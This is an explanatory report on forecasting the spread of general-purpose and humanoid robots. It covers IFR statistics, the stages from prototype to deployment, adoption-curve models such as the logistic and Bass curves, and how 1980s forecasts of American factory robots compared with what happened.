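# Forecasting the deployment of general-purpose robots from industrial indicators

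## What is being forecast

A general-purpose robot is a machine that people can use for many different physical tasks without specialists rebuilding or reprogramming it for each one. Few robots at work today fit that description. Each usually does only one job, such as welding, lifting, carrying or cleaning. To predict when general-purpose robots will be widely used, forecasters often look at industrial indicators such as the machines shown at trade fairs, venture capital invested in start-ups, customer trials and the number of robots shipped. Any of these can rise without general-purpose robots becoming common. Before interpreting the indicators, a forecaster has to decide which robots the forecast covers and how much use counts as wide.

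Published projections differ in what they measure and in how they define the robots. *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* (Felix and Yanase, 2026) cites three: a McKinsey estimate of a $370 billion market for general-purpose robotics by 2040, a Japanese national target of 10 million "AI robots" by the same year, and a Morgan Stanley projection of a $5 trillion humanoid market by 2050. The McKinsey and Morgan Stanley figures are market values, while the Japanese target is a number of machines. McKinsey's category is based on what the robots can do, and Morgan Stanley's on their shape. Because of these differences, one projection could prove right without the others doing so.

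### Arms, carriers and humanoids

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, publishes yearly robot counts in *World Robotics*. *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025), in its volume on factory robots, defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator (roughly, an arm) that is programmable in at least three axes, fixed or mobile, and intended for industrial automation.

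"Reprogrammable" and "multipurpose" have narrow meanings here, so a robot can be both without being general-purpose. A robot is reprogrammable if someone can change its motions without altering the mechanism, and multipurpose if someone can adapt it to a different application by physically altering it. A welding arm qualifies because an engineer could replace its torch with a gripper and program it to stack boxes. With a general-purpose robot, the customer wouldn't need the engineer. According to Felix and Yanase, industrial and early-stage robots typically do a single repetitive task, and each new task requires reprogramming or new training data. Their company is building a robot platform meant to fix this, so they have a reason to stress the problem, though the IFR also lists more intuitive programming among the things humanoids still need. Solving the problem is attractive mostly for financial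 reasons, because a buyer could spread the price of one robot across several jobs in the same building.

The IFR classes mobile warehouse robots as service robots, even when they work in a factory. Müller, Jurkat and colleagues (2025) explain in *World Robotics 2025*, the companion volume on service robots, that this is because these machines usually have neither three axes nor any ability to handle objects. They also warn that "autonomous mobile robot" is a marketing term with no definition in the international standard. An automated guided vehicle, which follows markers or external commands along a fixed path, does not count as a robot under that standard. When a company mounts an arm on a mobile base, the IFR counts the arm as an industrial robot and the base as a service robot, so adding the two totals counts some machines twice.

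The professional service robots in these statistics include warehouse carriers, floor cleaners for public places, delivery robots and firefighting robots. The IFR defines them as robots run by a trained operator, unlike consumer robots such as domestic vacuum cleaners, which people can use without training.

People most often confuse general-purpose robots with humanoids. In its *Humanoid Robot Survey*, the form on which manufacturers report their numbers, the IFR requires a humanoid to have a human-like torso, arms, human-like perception, and mobility on legs or wheels. Manufacturers report separately whether the robot has one purpose or several and whether it works without remote control. A robot that spends every shift moving the same bins from a shelf to a conveyor can therefore count as a humanoid, but it is not general-purpose if moving it to another job takes months of engineering.

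### Why body shape does not settle generality

There is a reasonable argument for giving robots a human shape. When the IFR introduced its 2025 position paper on humanoids, it said that a robot with human-like proportions and movements could have an advantage in our surroundings to the extent that they suit the human body. This argument covers where a robot can go and what it can reach, but not whether it can determine what to do there.

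*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, provides some direct evidence that new software and training data can widen the range of tasks a robot can do without a new kind of body. The team trained one model that takes in camera images and instructions in everyday language and outputs movements. The same trained model controlled a two-armed tabletop robot (ALOHA), a pair of Franka arms and a humanoid (Apollo), with no extra training for each machine. In some tests the humanoid carried out skills for which the team had collected data only on the tabletop robot. The team's earlier models for the Franka arms and for Apollo, which had the same kind of body then, could do little beyond variations of the tasks in their training.

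A developer ran these tests on its own set of 230 tasks, and the main score gave credit for partial progress. They show that generality can transfer between robot bodies, which is much weaker evidence than showing that any of the three machines could do a job reliably. The body still limits what a robot can do. For example, two arms bolted to a table might learn every task on that table but could not fetch anything from the next room.

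No fixed number of tasks makes a robot "general". *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, points out that generality is always relative to a scope, a standard of performance and a budget of resources. It also treats breadth and reliability as separate dimensions, because a machine with many fragile skills is limited in a different way from one with a few dependable skills. Counting tasks can overstate a robot's generality, because many tasks with different names use the same grasp and motion, or understate it, because a slightly more slippery surface can require quite different control.

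Researchers have not agreed on how to measure generalization. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, called its measurement "the Wild West of modern robotics", with each group testing different abilities in settings that others struggle to reproduce. They proposed sorting the tests by whether the change facing the robot is visual, semantic (what the instruction means) or behavioral (what movement it takes). The Google DeepMind team instead used four categories: changes in appearance, wording, required movement and the whole task. A high score in one category is weak evidence of success in the others; for example, a robot that copes with new lighting may still fail when given a new tool.

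A cruder test is probably better for forecasting: whether the customer's own staff can move the robot to a new kind of work within days and get results good enough to keep paying for. Humanoids and robots that pass this test could spread at very different speeds. Foundry Trade Journal's *Humanoid Robots*, a summary of the IFR position paper, reports the federation's view that "dedicated purpose humanoids are much closer to deployment" than general-purpose ones. A forecast of a million humanoids might therefore come true even if most of them do only one kind of work.

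### From prototype to wide use

Between a working prototype and a common machine lie several stages, and each one leaves a different doubt open.

| Stage | What has happened | What is still unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration | The robot has done a task before an audience or a camera | Whether it can do the task all day, in a place nobody prepared, without hidden help |
| Pilot | A customer has tried the robot on its own site for a limited time, paid or unpaid | Whether the customer will keep it |
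| Conditional order | A customer has announced a purchase that takes effect only if the robots meet agreed tests, prices or dates | Whether they will, and how many will arrive |
| Productive deployment | The robots do work that a customer pays for and relies on, outside a trial | Whether the customer will want more |
| Repeat order | A customer that has used the robots in its own operations buys more of them | Whether customers with other kinds of work will follow |
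| Large stock | Many robots are in use at once, across many sites | At what level adoption will flatten |

Not every robot goes through the list in sequence. For instance, a company that builds robots for its own warehouses may never announce an order.

Sellers and journalists use "deployed" for robots that have been ordered, shipped, placed in trials or put to paid work. Suppose a company has a conditional order for 1,000 humanoids and has shipped 200. Of those, 120 went to universities, showrooms and resellers, and 80 went to factories for trials. Ten of the 80 stayed on after the trial and now do paid work. On the same day, the company's deployments could appear as 1,000 in a headline about a "deal to deploy" humanoids, 200 in a sales chart of "deployed units", 80 in a press release about robots "deployed with customers", and ten in a factory manager's count. Mistaking the first figure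 for the last would overstate the number of robots doing paid work by a factor of 100.

Official counts reduce the ambiguity but do not remove it. In its humanoid survey, the IFR asks manufacturers for installations, which it defines as the start of productive operation at the customer's site. It accepts shipments from manufacturers that cannot supply installation figures. A total that combines the two can include robots that have shipped but are not yet in operation.

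Müller and colleagues note that the international standard classifies a teleoperated manipulator as a "robotic device" rather than a robot. The distinction matters for forecasting, even if customers may not care as long as the work gets done, because a machine that needs a person to steer it from another room moves the labor elsewhere and may save little of it.

### Installations, shipments and stock

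Installations are the robots that go into use during a period, normally a year. The stock is the number in use at a given date, and it can be many times larger. The IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) puts installations of industrial robots in 2025 at more than 600,000, up 11% on the year before, and the stock at 5 million, up 9%. The stock had more than doubled in seven years. China accounted for 354,000 of the installations, or 59%.

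Nobody goes around factories counting the 5 million. Müller explains that, except for Japan, whose robot association reports its own figure, the IFR assumes that each robot works for exactly 12 years and then leaves service at once. The estimate for the end of 2025 is therefore a running sum:

stock in 2025 = installations in 2014 + installations in 2015 + … + installations in 2025

The published figures are consistent on this basis. The count grew 9% to 5 million, an increase of about 400,000 robots. Factories installed over 600,000, so roughly 200,000 must have dropped out of the count, most of them because they had reached the assumed age limit.

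The stock of robots keeps growing as long as this year's installations exceed those of 12 years before, even if installations fall, so it is slow to reflect a downturn. It also depends heavily on how long the machines last. A study in 2000 suggested that industrial robots might last closer to 15 years, while Müller expects less than five for the low-cost models of recent years. The stock of humanoids will depend just as much on how long they last in daily work. At a steady 100,000 installations a year, a 12-year life would support a stock of 1.2 million, and a three-year life only 300,000. Adding up every humanoid ever shipped would overstate the stock more each year.

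Shipments are a further step away from use. A robot may leave the manufacturer in one year and start work in the next because it spends time in transit, in inventory or at a system integrator, the firm that builds a robot into a complete production cell. A reseller may also send it to another country without the manufacturer knowing. The IFR accepts shipment figures where it cannot get installation figures. The difference between the two is probably small for a mature product with steady sales, but it could be most of the units shipped for a new product whose makers are filling warehouses and showrooms.

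Service robots are harder to count. The IFR (2026) reports that almost 250,000 professional service robots were shipped worldwide in 2025, up 24%. According to the full release, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), reposted by LiveNews.co.nz, the numbers come from a sample of 238 suppliers and the IFR does not scale them up to the whole industry, so the true total is presumably higher. The IFR also strongly discourages comparing one year's report with another's. Transport and logistics robots made up nearly half of the sample's sales, while full-size humanoids made up under 3%, or about 7,000 units. The IFR says most current uses of humanoids are specialized and often need a person at the controls.

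These totals suggest what "wide use" might mean. If general-purpose robots went into service at the current rate for industrial robots, about 600,000 a year, it would take more than eight years to build a stock of 5 million, assuming each stays in service for 12 years. The IFR expects annual industrial installations to rise to 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. Its forecast is based partly on the opinions of leading robot manufacturers.

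### Four questions for every indicator

A leading indicator is a measure that moves before adoption does. Trade-show exhibits, funding rounds, pilots and shipments are all candidates, and the same four questions apply to each:

- What does it count? Robots, dollars, announcements and visitors are different things, and only some of them have much to do with work getting done.
- How far ahead does it move? An indicator that rises a few months before adoption is of little help to someone planning a decade out.
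- How often has it given a false alarm, meaning a rise that wide adoption did not follow within the period of the forecast?
- How easily can sellers inflate it? A company that needs investors has every reason to produce more of whatever investors are watching.

The IFR's installation count illustrates these questions. It counts robots that suppliers report as installed or shipped. It has no lead, since it measures adoption itself, and the 2025 figures came out only in September 2026. It could give a false alarm only if buyers received robots and never used them. Suppliers could inflate the numbers they report, but the IFR checks them against data from national associations and publishes only aggregates, so a company that exaggerated would get no publicity for it. The count is therefore trustworthy but late, while an announcement of a conditional order comes much earlier and gives all the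 publicity to the company that makes it. This trade-off probably recurs, because the earlier a signal appears in the sequence of stages, the less a seller has to accomplish to produce it.

Measuring the false-alarm rate is the hardest part, because there have been few waves of automation. Examples include American factory robots in the 1980s and mobile robots in warehouses, but even a generous list would not run to dozens. Suppose an indicator had risen before five separate waves, and adoption had followed every time. An indicator with a true false-alarm rate of 45% would still produce five successes in a row about one time in twenty (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05), so by the usual statistical standard we could not rule out a rate that high. With a hundred waves and no failures, the highest rate we could not rule out would be about 3%. Both figures are optimistic, because they depend on the waves being independent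 and on historians remembering the failures as well as the successes.

The practical alternative is to compare past waves whose outcomes are known, examining what the indicator showed at the time and why it was right or wrong. This cannot yield a dependable percentage, but one clear case is enough to show that an indicator can fail. The comparison can also identify the conditions behind the failure, such as orders that customers could cancel or prices too high relative to the wages saved. A forecaster can then check whether those conditions hold for the robots on sale now.

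## How adoption curves work and what early data can tell

New machines usually spread along an S-curve: slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once most of the buyers who want one have it. We can compare waves of automation by comparing the numbers that determine the shape of each curve. The economist Zvi Griliches did this in 1957 for hybrid corn, which breeders had to adapt separately to each growing region. According to Stokey (2018), he described each region's curve by the date when hybrids reached 10% of the corn acreage, the curve's slope, and its ceiling, the share at which it flattened. A robot forecast needs the same three numbers, and the ceiling is the hardest to estimate from early data.

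### The logistic curve

In the simplest S-curve, the logistic, growth feeds on itself. Each robot at work shows other firms what it can do and gives its maker practice, so a larger stock brings more sales. If nothing held sales back, a stock of N robots would grow at a constant proportional rate r, which is exponential growth. The logistic adds a brake. As the stock nears a ceiling K, fewer places remain for new robots, and growth shrinks in proportion to the share of the ceiling still unfilled:

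dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

The equation has an exact solution, because the ratio of filled to unfilled places, N/(K − N), grows exponentially at rate r. Starting from N₀ robots at time zero, rearranging gives:

N(t) = K / [1 + (K/N₀ − 1)e^(−rt)]

On a logistic curve, the stock of robots (N) gains the most units per year when it is half the ceiling (K). Far below that point, N/K is close to zero, so the ceiling barely slows growth and the curve looks almost exactly exponential.

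### First buyers and imitators

The logistic curve cannot start from nothing: with no robots in use, the equation gives no growth. Somebody has to buy first without a neighbor to copy. Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, published a model in 1969 that allows for this. Let m be the number of eventual buyers (the ceiling again) and F the share of them who have bought so far:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The second bracket is the share of potential buyers who have yet to buy, and the first is the chance, per year, that one of them does. Part of that chance, p, does not depend on what others have done. Bass called it the coefficient of innovation, and for robots it would cover firms that buy because of a sales pitch or their own tests. The rest, qF, rises as more firms buy, and q is called the coefficient of imitation. When p is zero, the Bass model becomes the logistic curve.

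Yearly sales to new buyers are m times dF/dt. If q is larger than p, they rise while imitation is gaining strength and fall once too few buyers are left. Setting the derivative of (p + qF)(1 − F) to zero puts the peak at F = (q − p)/2q, a little under half the market, and the time from launch to peak sales is:

t* = ln(q/p) / (p + q)

If q is smaller than p, sales are highest at launch. For past products, mostly consumer goods, p averages about 0.03 a year and q about 0.38, which puts the peak 6.2 years after launch. Lowering p to 0.01 delays the peak to 9.3 years.

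The ceiling m does not appear in the formula for the peak, which might suggest that a forecaster can date the peak without knowing the size of the market. In practice the forecaster has to estimate p and q from early sales, and there the ceiling gets in the way. Writing N for the number of buyers so far and multiplying out the brackets gives:

dN/dt = pm + (q − p)N − (q/m)N²

While N is small, the last term is negligible, so we can estimate pm and q − p from early sales, but not m. For example, a market with 1 million eventual buyers, p = 0.01 and q = 0.38, and one with 10 million, p = 0.001 and q = 0.371, both begin with sales of 10,000 a year. After five years, the first has about 134,000 buyers and the second about 144,000, a gap of 7%. But sales peak after 9.3 years in the first market and 15.9 years in the second.

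The Bass model also counts only first purchases, so it describes the number of firms using robots better than the number of robots in use. Robot shipments can keep climbing after the flow of new customers has peaked, because firms that like a robot buy more and replace the ones that wear out.

### Profit, outlay and the speed of imitation

Neither equation explains why some machines spread faster than others. Edwin Mansfield, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, offered an explanation in 1961 with a model of how an innovation spreads from firm to firm. Stokey notes that the original study covered 12 innovations in coal mining, iron and steel, brewing and railroads, all but one of them involving heavy equipment. In *Robots and the Imitation Process*, Mansfield (1990) recalls that economists later applied the model to dozens more innovations, from the diesel locomotive to numerically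 controlled machine tools.

In the model, the chance that a firm without the innovation adopts it rises with the share of firms that already have it. This produces a logistic curve, but now the rate r has causes. In its simplest form:

r = a + b × profitability − c × outlay

The constant a differs between industries, and b and c are positive. A high expected return gives managers a reason to risk an unfamiliar machine, and a small outlay limits the firm's loss if the machine fails. As other firms adopt the machine and report their results, the risk falls for those still waiting.

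Mansfield's later review of the evidence, *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, adds other influences on how fast an innovation spreads, including how much the gain varies between firms, how many firms the industry has and how unequal they are in size. Large firms tend to adopt first even when the expected profit is the same. Innovations spread more slowly when they require new knowledge from the user or coordination among several organizations, and general-purpose robots are meant to remove roughly this burden. In coal, steel, railroads and brewing, it generally took more than ten years from the first commercial use for all the major American firms to begin using an important new technique, even when it was profitable.

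Mansfield (1988), in *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, applied the model to factory robots, using random samples of 100 major American firms and 75 Japanese ones. Robot use took an average of about 12 years across ten American industries, and about 8 years across four Japanese ones, to spread from the first user to half of an industry's major potential users. The same spread took only about 5 years in the United States for numerically controlled machine tools, an earlier technology that cuts metal by following a program.

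Individual industries varied widely around these averages. Within the United States the figure was 3 years in steel and 20 in nonferrous metals. The mix of industries doesn't explain Japan's lead, since carmakers took 15 years in the United States and 6 in Japan, and electrical equipment makers took 17 years in the United States and 2 in Japan. Mansfield found that the 1961 model described both countries reasonably well and that Japan's later start could account for the whole difference in speed, because Japanese firms could learn from earlier experience in the United States and elsewhere. If that is right, later adopters benefit from the years an industry spends on its first robots, so slow early adoption in one place is a poor guide to the pace in places that start later.

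These figures count firms that had started using robots, so a firm with one robot counts as much as a firm with a thousand. The gap in robots per employee was much larger. In 1985 the Japanese firms in the sample used about four to eight times as many robots per 10,000 employees as the American firms, depending on the industry. Mansfield attributed much of this gap to the minimum return managers required before investing, which was often 20% in Japan and 30% or more in the United States. If the Japanese firms had required the American return, their robot use would have fallen by half or more. Forecasters therefore have two curves to predict, the number of users and the number of robots per user, and these can have quite different ceilings. A count of companies that have tried a humanoid measures only the number of users.

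### Following the leader

If countries that adopt robots late follow the same path as early adopters, a forecaster could use the leader's past to predict a later adopter's future. Tani (1987) tried this in *International Comparisons of Industrial Robot Penetration*, written at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria. Tani first had to make the counts comparable, because Japan's robot association included hand-operated manipulators and machines with a fixed sequence of motions, which other countries did not regard as robots. Without them, Japan had 7.5 robots per thousand manufacturing workers in 1985, compared with 1.2 in West Germany, 1.0 in the United States and 0.5 in Britain.

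The countries' lines rose at similar slopes on a logarithmic scale, so Tani fitted one growth rate to six countries together, using 51 yearly observations from 1974 to 1985, and let each country differ only by a delay. The common growth rate was 47% a year. The paper's summary lists delays of 4.4 to 7.8 years behind Japan, but its regression table has slightly different figures: 4.3 years for the United States, 4.9 for West Germany, 5.8 for Italy, 6.3 for France and 7.5 for Britain.

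The fit explains 96% of the variation, but any set of steeply rising lines would score well on that measure. The American delay behind Japan grew from less than a year in 1974 to about five and a half years at the end of 1985, when the United States reached the number of robots per worker that Japan had passed in mid-1980. Sweden had more robots per worker than Japan until 1980, but the regression leaves out both Sweden and Belgium. Tani cautions that in such small countries one large company's purchases can move the national figure. The countries also used their robots differently. Assembly, mostly in the electrical industry, accounted for about 40% of Japanese robots, against about 10% in most of the European countries, where welding in car plants dominated.

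Growth at a constant rate also has no ceiling. At 47% a year, Japan would have had one robot for every factory worker before the end of 1998. Forecasters can therefore use this method to estimate when a follower might reach a level the leader has already reached, but not where either will stop. For humanoids, no leader yet has a long enough record to use for comparison.

### Two ceilings, one set of early data

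Suppose that 50,000 humanoids are in use and that the stock would double every year if nothing held it back (r = ln 2, about 0.69). In one world the ceiling is a million, because the robots turn out to suit only a few kinds of factory and warehouse work. In the other it is a billion, because they can do most physical jobs. Putting both ceilings into the logistic formula gives:

| Years from start | Stock, ceiling of 1 million | Stock, ceiling of 1 billion | Shortfall in the first world |
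| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 | none |
| 1 | 95,000 | 100,000 | 5% |
| 2 | 174,000 | 200,000 | 13% |
| 3 | 296,000 | 400,000 | 26% |
| 4 | 457,000 | 799,000 | 43% |

The ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand, but after three years the stocks differ by only about a quarter. Market trackers' counts of humanoid shipments in the same half-year differ by about 30%, so an observer in either scenario could find a credible count to support either ceiling.

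Growth rates may be more reliable than totals, because a tracker's errors are probably much the same from year to year. A consistent count could show growth slowing from 90% in the first year to 70% in the third in the first world, and staying at 100% in the second. But the observer doesn't know in advance that the underlying rate is 100%, and could mistake the first world's figures for steady growth of 81% a year with no ceiling. Growth at that rate also leads from 50,000 to 296,000 in three years, and is never more than 6% away from the first world's figures in between. A shortage of parts or a weak year for factory investment could easily cause a deviation of that size.

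In *Future Penetration of Advanced Industrial Robots in the Japanese Manufacturing Industry*, Tani (1987) fitted a logistic curve to the number of advanced robots in Japanese factories up to 1985. Advanced robots were those that replayed taught motions, followed numerical programs or used sensors to adjust what they did. The curve explained 99.9% of the variation and levelled off at 141,600 robots. Tani preferred a model that accounted for costs, in which robot prices fell by about 10% each time cumulative production doubled, and factories used more robots as they became cheaper relative to wages. This model forecast 365,200 robots by 1995, more than two and a half times the logistic ceiling. Japan's robot association, which had surveyed users, expected 327,400.

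The cost model was hardly more reliable. It assumed wages would rise 2% a year. With no rise, it forecast 117,500 robots in 1995, and with a 4% rise, nearly 1.2 million. Tani judged it too sensitive to wages, and an alternative version forecast only 155,000. An almost perfect fit to past data still allowed forecasts for just ten years ahead to differ by a factor of ten.

In the same data, adoption of the simpler kinds of robot was already levelling off in Japan while adoption of the advanced kinds was still rising. This also makes a ceiling harder to estimate, because a better version of a technology can raise the limit that an earlier version was approaching. A plateau in humanoids that carry bins would be weak evidence about the ceiling for humanoids that can also repair machines.

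Early data are still useful for short forecasts. In the example, the stock passes half a million after 4.2 years under the low ceiling and 3.3 years under the high one, a difference most planners could tolerate. But it reaches half its ceiling after 4.2 years under the low ceiling and 14.3 years under the high one. Forecasters have to estimate the ceiling from other evidence, such as how many jobs the robots can do reliably and at what price employers would choose them.

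### A billion humanoids by 2050

Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, fit a more flexible curve to humanoids. They call the robots androids and measure the stock, a, in billions:

da/dt = (q + ra) exp(Ka^γ)

The first bracket works as it does in the Bass model. The constant q (not Bass's q) is the number of robots factories would make each year however few were already in use, fitted at about 10,500. The term ra is growth proportional to the stock, with r fitted at 0.65 per year. The exponential slows growth as the stock rises, because K is negative (−1.89), and γ (0.59) spreads the slowdown over the whole period instead of concentrating it near the end. At a billion robots, the exponential has cut growth to about 15% of what it would otherwise be, but it never reaches zero, so the curve has no ceiling. Continued past 2050, the curve reaches about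 4 billion robots in 2100, when the United Nations expects about 10 billion people.

The curve has to pass through 10,000 humanoids in 2025, a rough estimate by the demographer Joseph Chamie, and 1 billion in 2050, a figure from Morgan Stanley's scenario. For the years between, Zaccone and colleagues took the bank's separate scenario for the United States, which rises from 40,000 humanoids in 2030 to 62.7 million in 2050, and scaled it up so that its 2050 figure equals 1 billion. That gave them 12 points, 11 of them from the bank.

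Their equation then matches the points with a typical error of about 3%, while a logistic curve through the same anchors typically misses by a factor of about 1.6. A statistical score that penalizes extra parameters also favors their equation by a wide margin. But the score counts each point as independent evidence, when nearly all of them come from one smooth curve drawn by Morgan Stanley. The match therefore shows only that the equation is flexible enough to reproduce that curve. If Morgan Stanley had forecast 300 million instead of a billion, the same procedure would have produced a curve through 300 million, presumably with about as good a fit.

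Zaccone and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the exercise a scenario calibration and writing that the fit is "not evidence of predictive accuracy for future global deployments." But someone who collects forecasts and finds a billion humanoids in both a bank's report and an academic paper may mistakenly count them as two sources in agreement, when the paper's number is copied from the bank's.

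Actual counts could test the curve's predictions. Starting from 10,000 robots, its fitted values imply a stock of about 34,000 after one year, 79,000 after two, and more than 600,000 in 2030. Counts far from these values would be evidence against the scenario's timing, but counts close to them would be only weak evidence that the stock will reach a billion, for the same reason that three years of data could not separate the two ceilings above.

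### When robots build robots

All the curves so far assume that people organize the making of robots. Zaccone and colleagues treat the alternative separately. Suppose each working humanoid contributes to the production of r_A new humanoids a year, counting its share of the whole chain from materials to final assembly, and that a fraction δ_A of the stock retires each year. Output per robot may also change as the stock grows, which they represent with a feedback term K_R. The condition for the robot population to sustain its own growth is:

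P = (r_A/δ_A) exp(K_R a) > 1

Without feedback, P is the number of new robots that one robot helps produce over its working life, much like the reproduction number of an epidemic. If robots last ten years on average, δ_A is 0.1, and each must help produce more than one new robot per decade. Below that rate, retirements outpace the production that robots contribute, and the stock grows only as long as human-run production makes up the difference. Positive feedback can create a tipping point. With r_A/δ_A at 0.9 and K_R at 0.1, P passes 1 when the stock reaches about 1.05 billion. Negative feedback can instead halt growth at a finite stock.

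None of this comes from the fit to the bank's scenario, in which robots build no robots, and nobody has measured r_A or K_R. Even if P passes the threshold of 1, the number of robots will depend on how far P exceeds 1 and for how long. Zaccone and colleagues calculate that, if robots begin contributing in 2050, last ten years and have no feedback, r_A would have to be about 0.13 for humanoids to equal people in number by 2100. When they varied five uncertain inputs across 4,096 combinations and removed human-run production once the robots had taken over, the required value ranged from about 0.1 to 0.34. It depended most on the robots' service life and least on the number of humanoids in 2025, which is the figure people argue about now.

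A forecaster could easily mistake an ordinary factory for the beginning of this process. Imagine a plant in which 100 humanoids help to assemble 10,000 humanoids a year. That is 100 new robots per robot per year, far above any threshold, but people and conventional machines would still mine the metals, make the chips and motors, generate the power and do most of the assembly. Zaccone and colleagues note that full industrial autonomy would require closing several such production chains at once. The plant's r_A would therefore be a tiny fraction of 100, and could well be below the 0.1 needed to replace robots that last ten years.

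## How forecasts of American factory robots in the 1980s turned out

In the early 1980s, several analysts, companies and researchers forecast how many industrial robots American factories would have in 1990. All the forecasts were too high, most by a factor of two to four. But in 1985 the number of robots was still roughly in line with the forecasts, so anyone who checked then would have found little wrong.

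### What forecasters knew in 1982

Forecasters had little evidence. The government published no statistics on robots. The industry's trade association, the Robot Institute of America, counted 4,700 in American factories at the end of 1981. Hunt and Hunt (1983) reviewed the evidence in *Human Resource Implications of Robotics*, written for the Upjohn Institute, a nonprofit employment research center in Michigan. They estimated that about 2,100 robots were sold in 1982, roughly as many as in 1981, which brought the total to between 6,800 and 7,000 by the end of the year. Most of these robots welded, painted or moved parts in and out of machines, and the car industry was the main user.

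Flat sales were a disappointment because revenue had grown by about half in 1981, a Detroit trade show in March 1982 had drawn more visitors than expected, and General Motors (GM), General Electric and IBM were all planning to make robots. But the recession lasted longer than most businesses had expected. Hunt and Hunt thought steady sales during a recession were a sign of strength and expected rapid growth to follow.

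Sales in 1982 may have risen rather than stayed flat. According to survey figures in *Programmable Automation Industries* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1984), American makers' domestic shipments rose from 1,507 robots in 1981 to 2,107 in 1982. More than half of the increase came from a catch-all category that included small teaching devices, while shipments of spot welders fell by a third. Forecasters could therefore have called 1982 strong or weak, depending on which robots they counted.

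The press made much bolder claims than the industry did. *Newsweek* printed an estimate that 800,000 Americans would work in robot production by 1990, more than the country's car industry employed at the time. In 1989 the surviving American robot makers had 1,345 employees, according to the U.S. Commerce Department's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry* (1991). *Time* recalled in 1987 that some had expected sales of as much as $4 billion by 1990, but orders in 1990 came to $517 million.

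### The forecasts and their scores

Forecasts from people who knew the industry were more cautious. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race* (1991) put the number of robots in the United States at 37,000, compared with 176,000 in Japan. The table below compares the American figure with the forecasts that Hunt and Hunt collected and with their own.

The last column shows roughly when the American stock reached each forecast level. For levels above 53,000, the dates assume steady growth between two later estimates by the trade association, by then called the Robotic Industries Association. The first is 53,000 robots, from WardsAuto's *Record robot sales* (1995), and the second is the association's own figure of about 158,000 for 2005.

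| Forecaster | Forecast stock in 1990 | Forecast divided by outcome | Year the stock reached it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laura Conigliaro, investment analyst | 122,000 | 3.3 | about 2003 |
| Paul Aron, Daiwa Securities | 94,000–95,000 | 2.6 | about 2000 |
| Michigan Delphi panel | 150,000 | 4.1 | about 2005 |
| Joseph Engelberger, robot manufacturer | 150,000 | 4.1 | about 2005 |
| Robot Institute of America | 75,000–100,000 | 2.0–2.7 | about 1998–2001 |
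| Hunt and Hunt | 50,000–100,000 | 1.4–2.7 | about 1994–2001 |

Hunt and Hunt came closest, though even their minimum was about a third too high. They expected a shortage of engineers, slow economic growth and reluctance among small firms to slow the adoption of robots. They also thought factories would have to reorganize production to benefit much from them, so they treated 100,000 robots as a maximum, whereas others offered similar numbers as their best guess.

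The Michigan forecast came from a Delphi survey run by the University of Michigan and the Society of Manufacturing Engineers. In a Delphi survey, experts answer questions independently, then answer again in further rounds to try to reach a consensus. The method assumes that the group's opinion is better than any single member's. The Michigan survey had 36 to 60 participants and three rounds, with more than 200 questions in the first. Hunt and Hunt note that the results were interim and did not yet meet the usual Delphi standard for consensus. As many as 90% of the participants worked for companies that used robots, so sellers' optimism cannot explain why the panel's forecast was one of the two highest.

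Hunt and Hunt had to calculate the number of robots from the panel's forecasts of sales and prices. The panel expected sales of nearly $2 billion in 1990 or 1991 and an average price of $30,000 per robot. It also expected buyers to get 40% of their robots as part of larger systems, in which the robot made up 30% of the cost. If R is the value of the robots alone, total sales are 0.6R for robots sold singly plus 0.4R/0.3 for the systems, or about 1.93R. R is then about $1 billion, enough for 33,333 robots a year. If the robot had made up 25% of a system's cost instead, the same sales would have meant about 29,000 robots.

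The forecasts of annual sales were further off than the forecasts of the stock. For 1990, Aron expected sales of 21,575 robots, Conigliaro 31,350 and Engelberger possibly 40,000. North American companies ordered only 12,744 robots in 2000, according to Assembly Magazine's *North American Robot Suppliers Almost Set Sales Record* (2001). They ordered a record 18,228 in 2005, which was still below the lowest of these forecasts for 1990. The stock did reach 150,000, about 15 years late, because robots had been accumulating for two decades.

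### General Motors' plan

GM was the largest buyer of robots, and Hunt and Hunt relied heavily on carmakers' announced plans for their forecast of the car industry. In April 1982, GM displayed these goals at its Technical Center:

| Task | In use, 1980 | Goal for 1985 | Goal for 1990 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Welding | 138 | 1,700 | 2,700 |
| Painting | 47 | 650 | 1,500 |
| Assembly | 17 | 1,200 | 5,000 |
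| Machine loading | 68 | 1,200 | 4,000 |
| Parts transfer | 32 | 250 | 800 |
| Total | 302 | 5,000 | 14,000 |

GM expected to install 64% of the robots in its plan, and 76% of the assembly robots, after 1985. Welding robots already worked well in car plants because the parts arrived in exactly the same position every time. Assembly was harder. A robot might have to put together 8 to 16 parts perfectly, 14 hours a day, and Hunt and Hunt observed that nobody had yet shown that robots could do this reliably in a factory.

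By September 1985, GM expected to have about 10,000 robots in its plants or on order by the end of the year, and had raised its estimate for 1990 above its earlier figure of 20,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM Venture Now No. 1 in Robotics*. Because the 10,000 includes orders, it does not show that GM was ahead of its goal of 5,000 for 1985.

GM's total for 1990 has to be inferred. Tech Monitor, a trade news service, wrote in 1987 that GM had made up 40% of the American robot market. If GM also owned 40% of the country's 37,000 robots, it had just under 15,000, close to its original goal. This estimate is rough because GM's share of purchases varied from year to year. But more than 20,000 robots would have been over half of the national stock, so GM almost certainly missed its revised estimate. It reached that level later, and *Robot Connectivity Boosts GM Productivity* (Wagman,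 2017) gives its total as 30,000.

### On schedule until 1985

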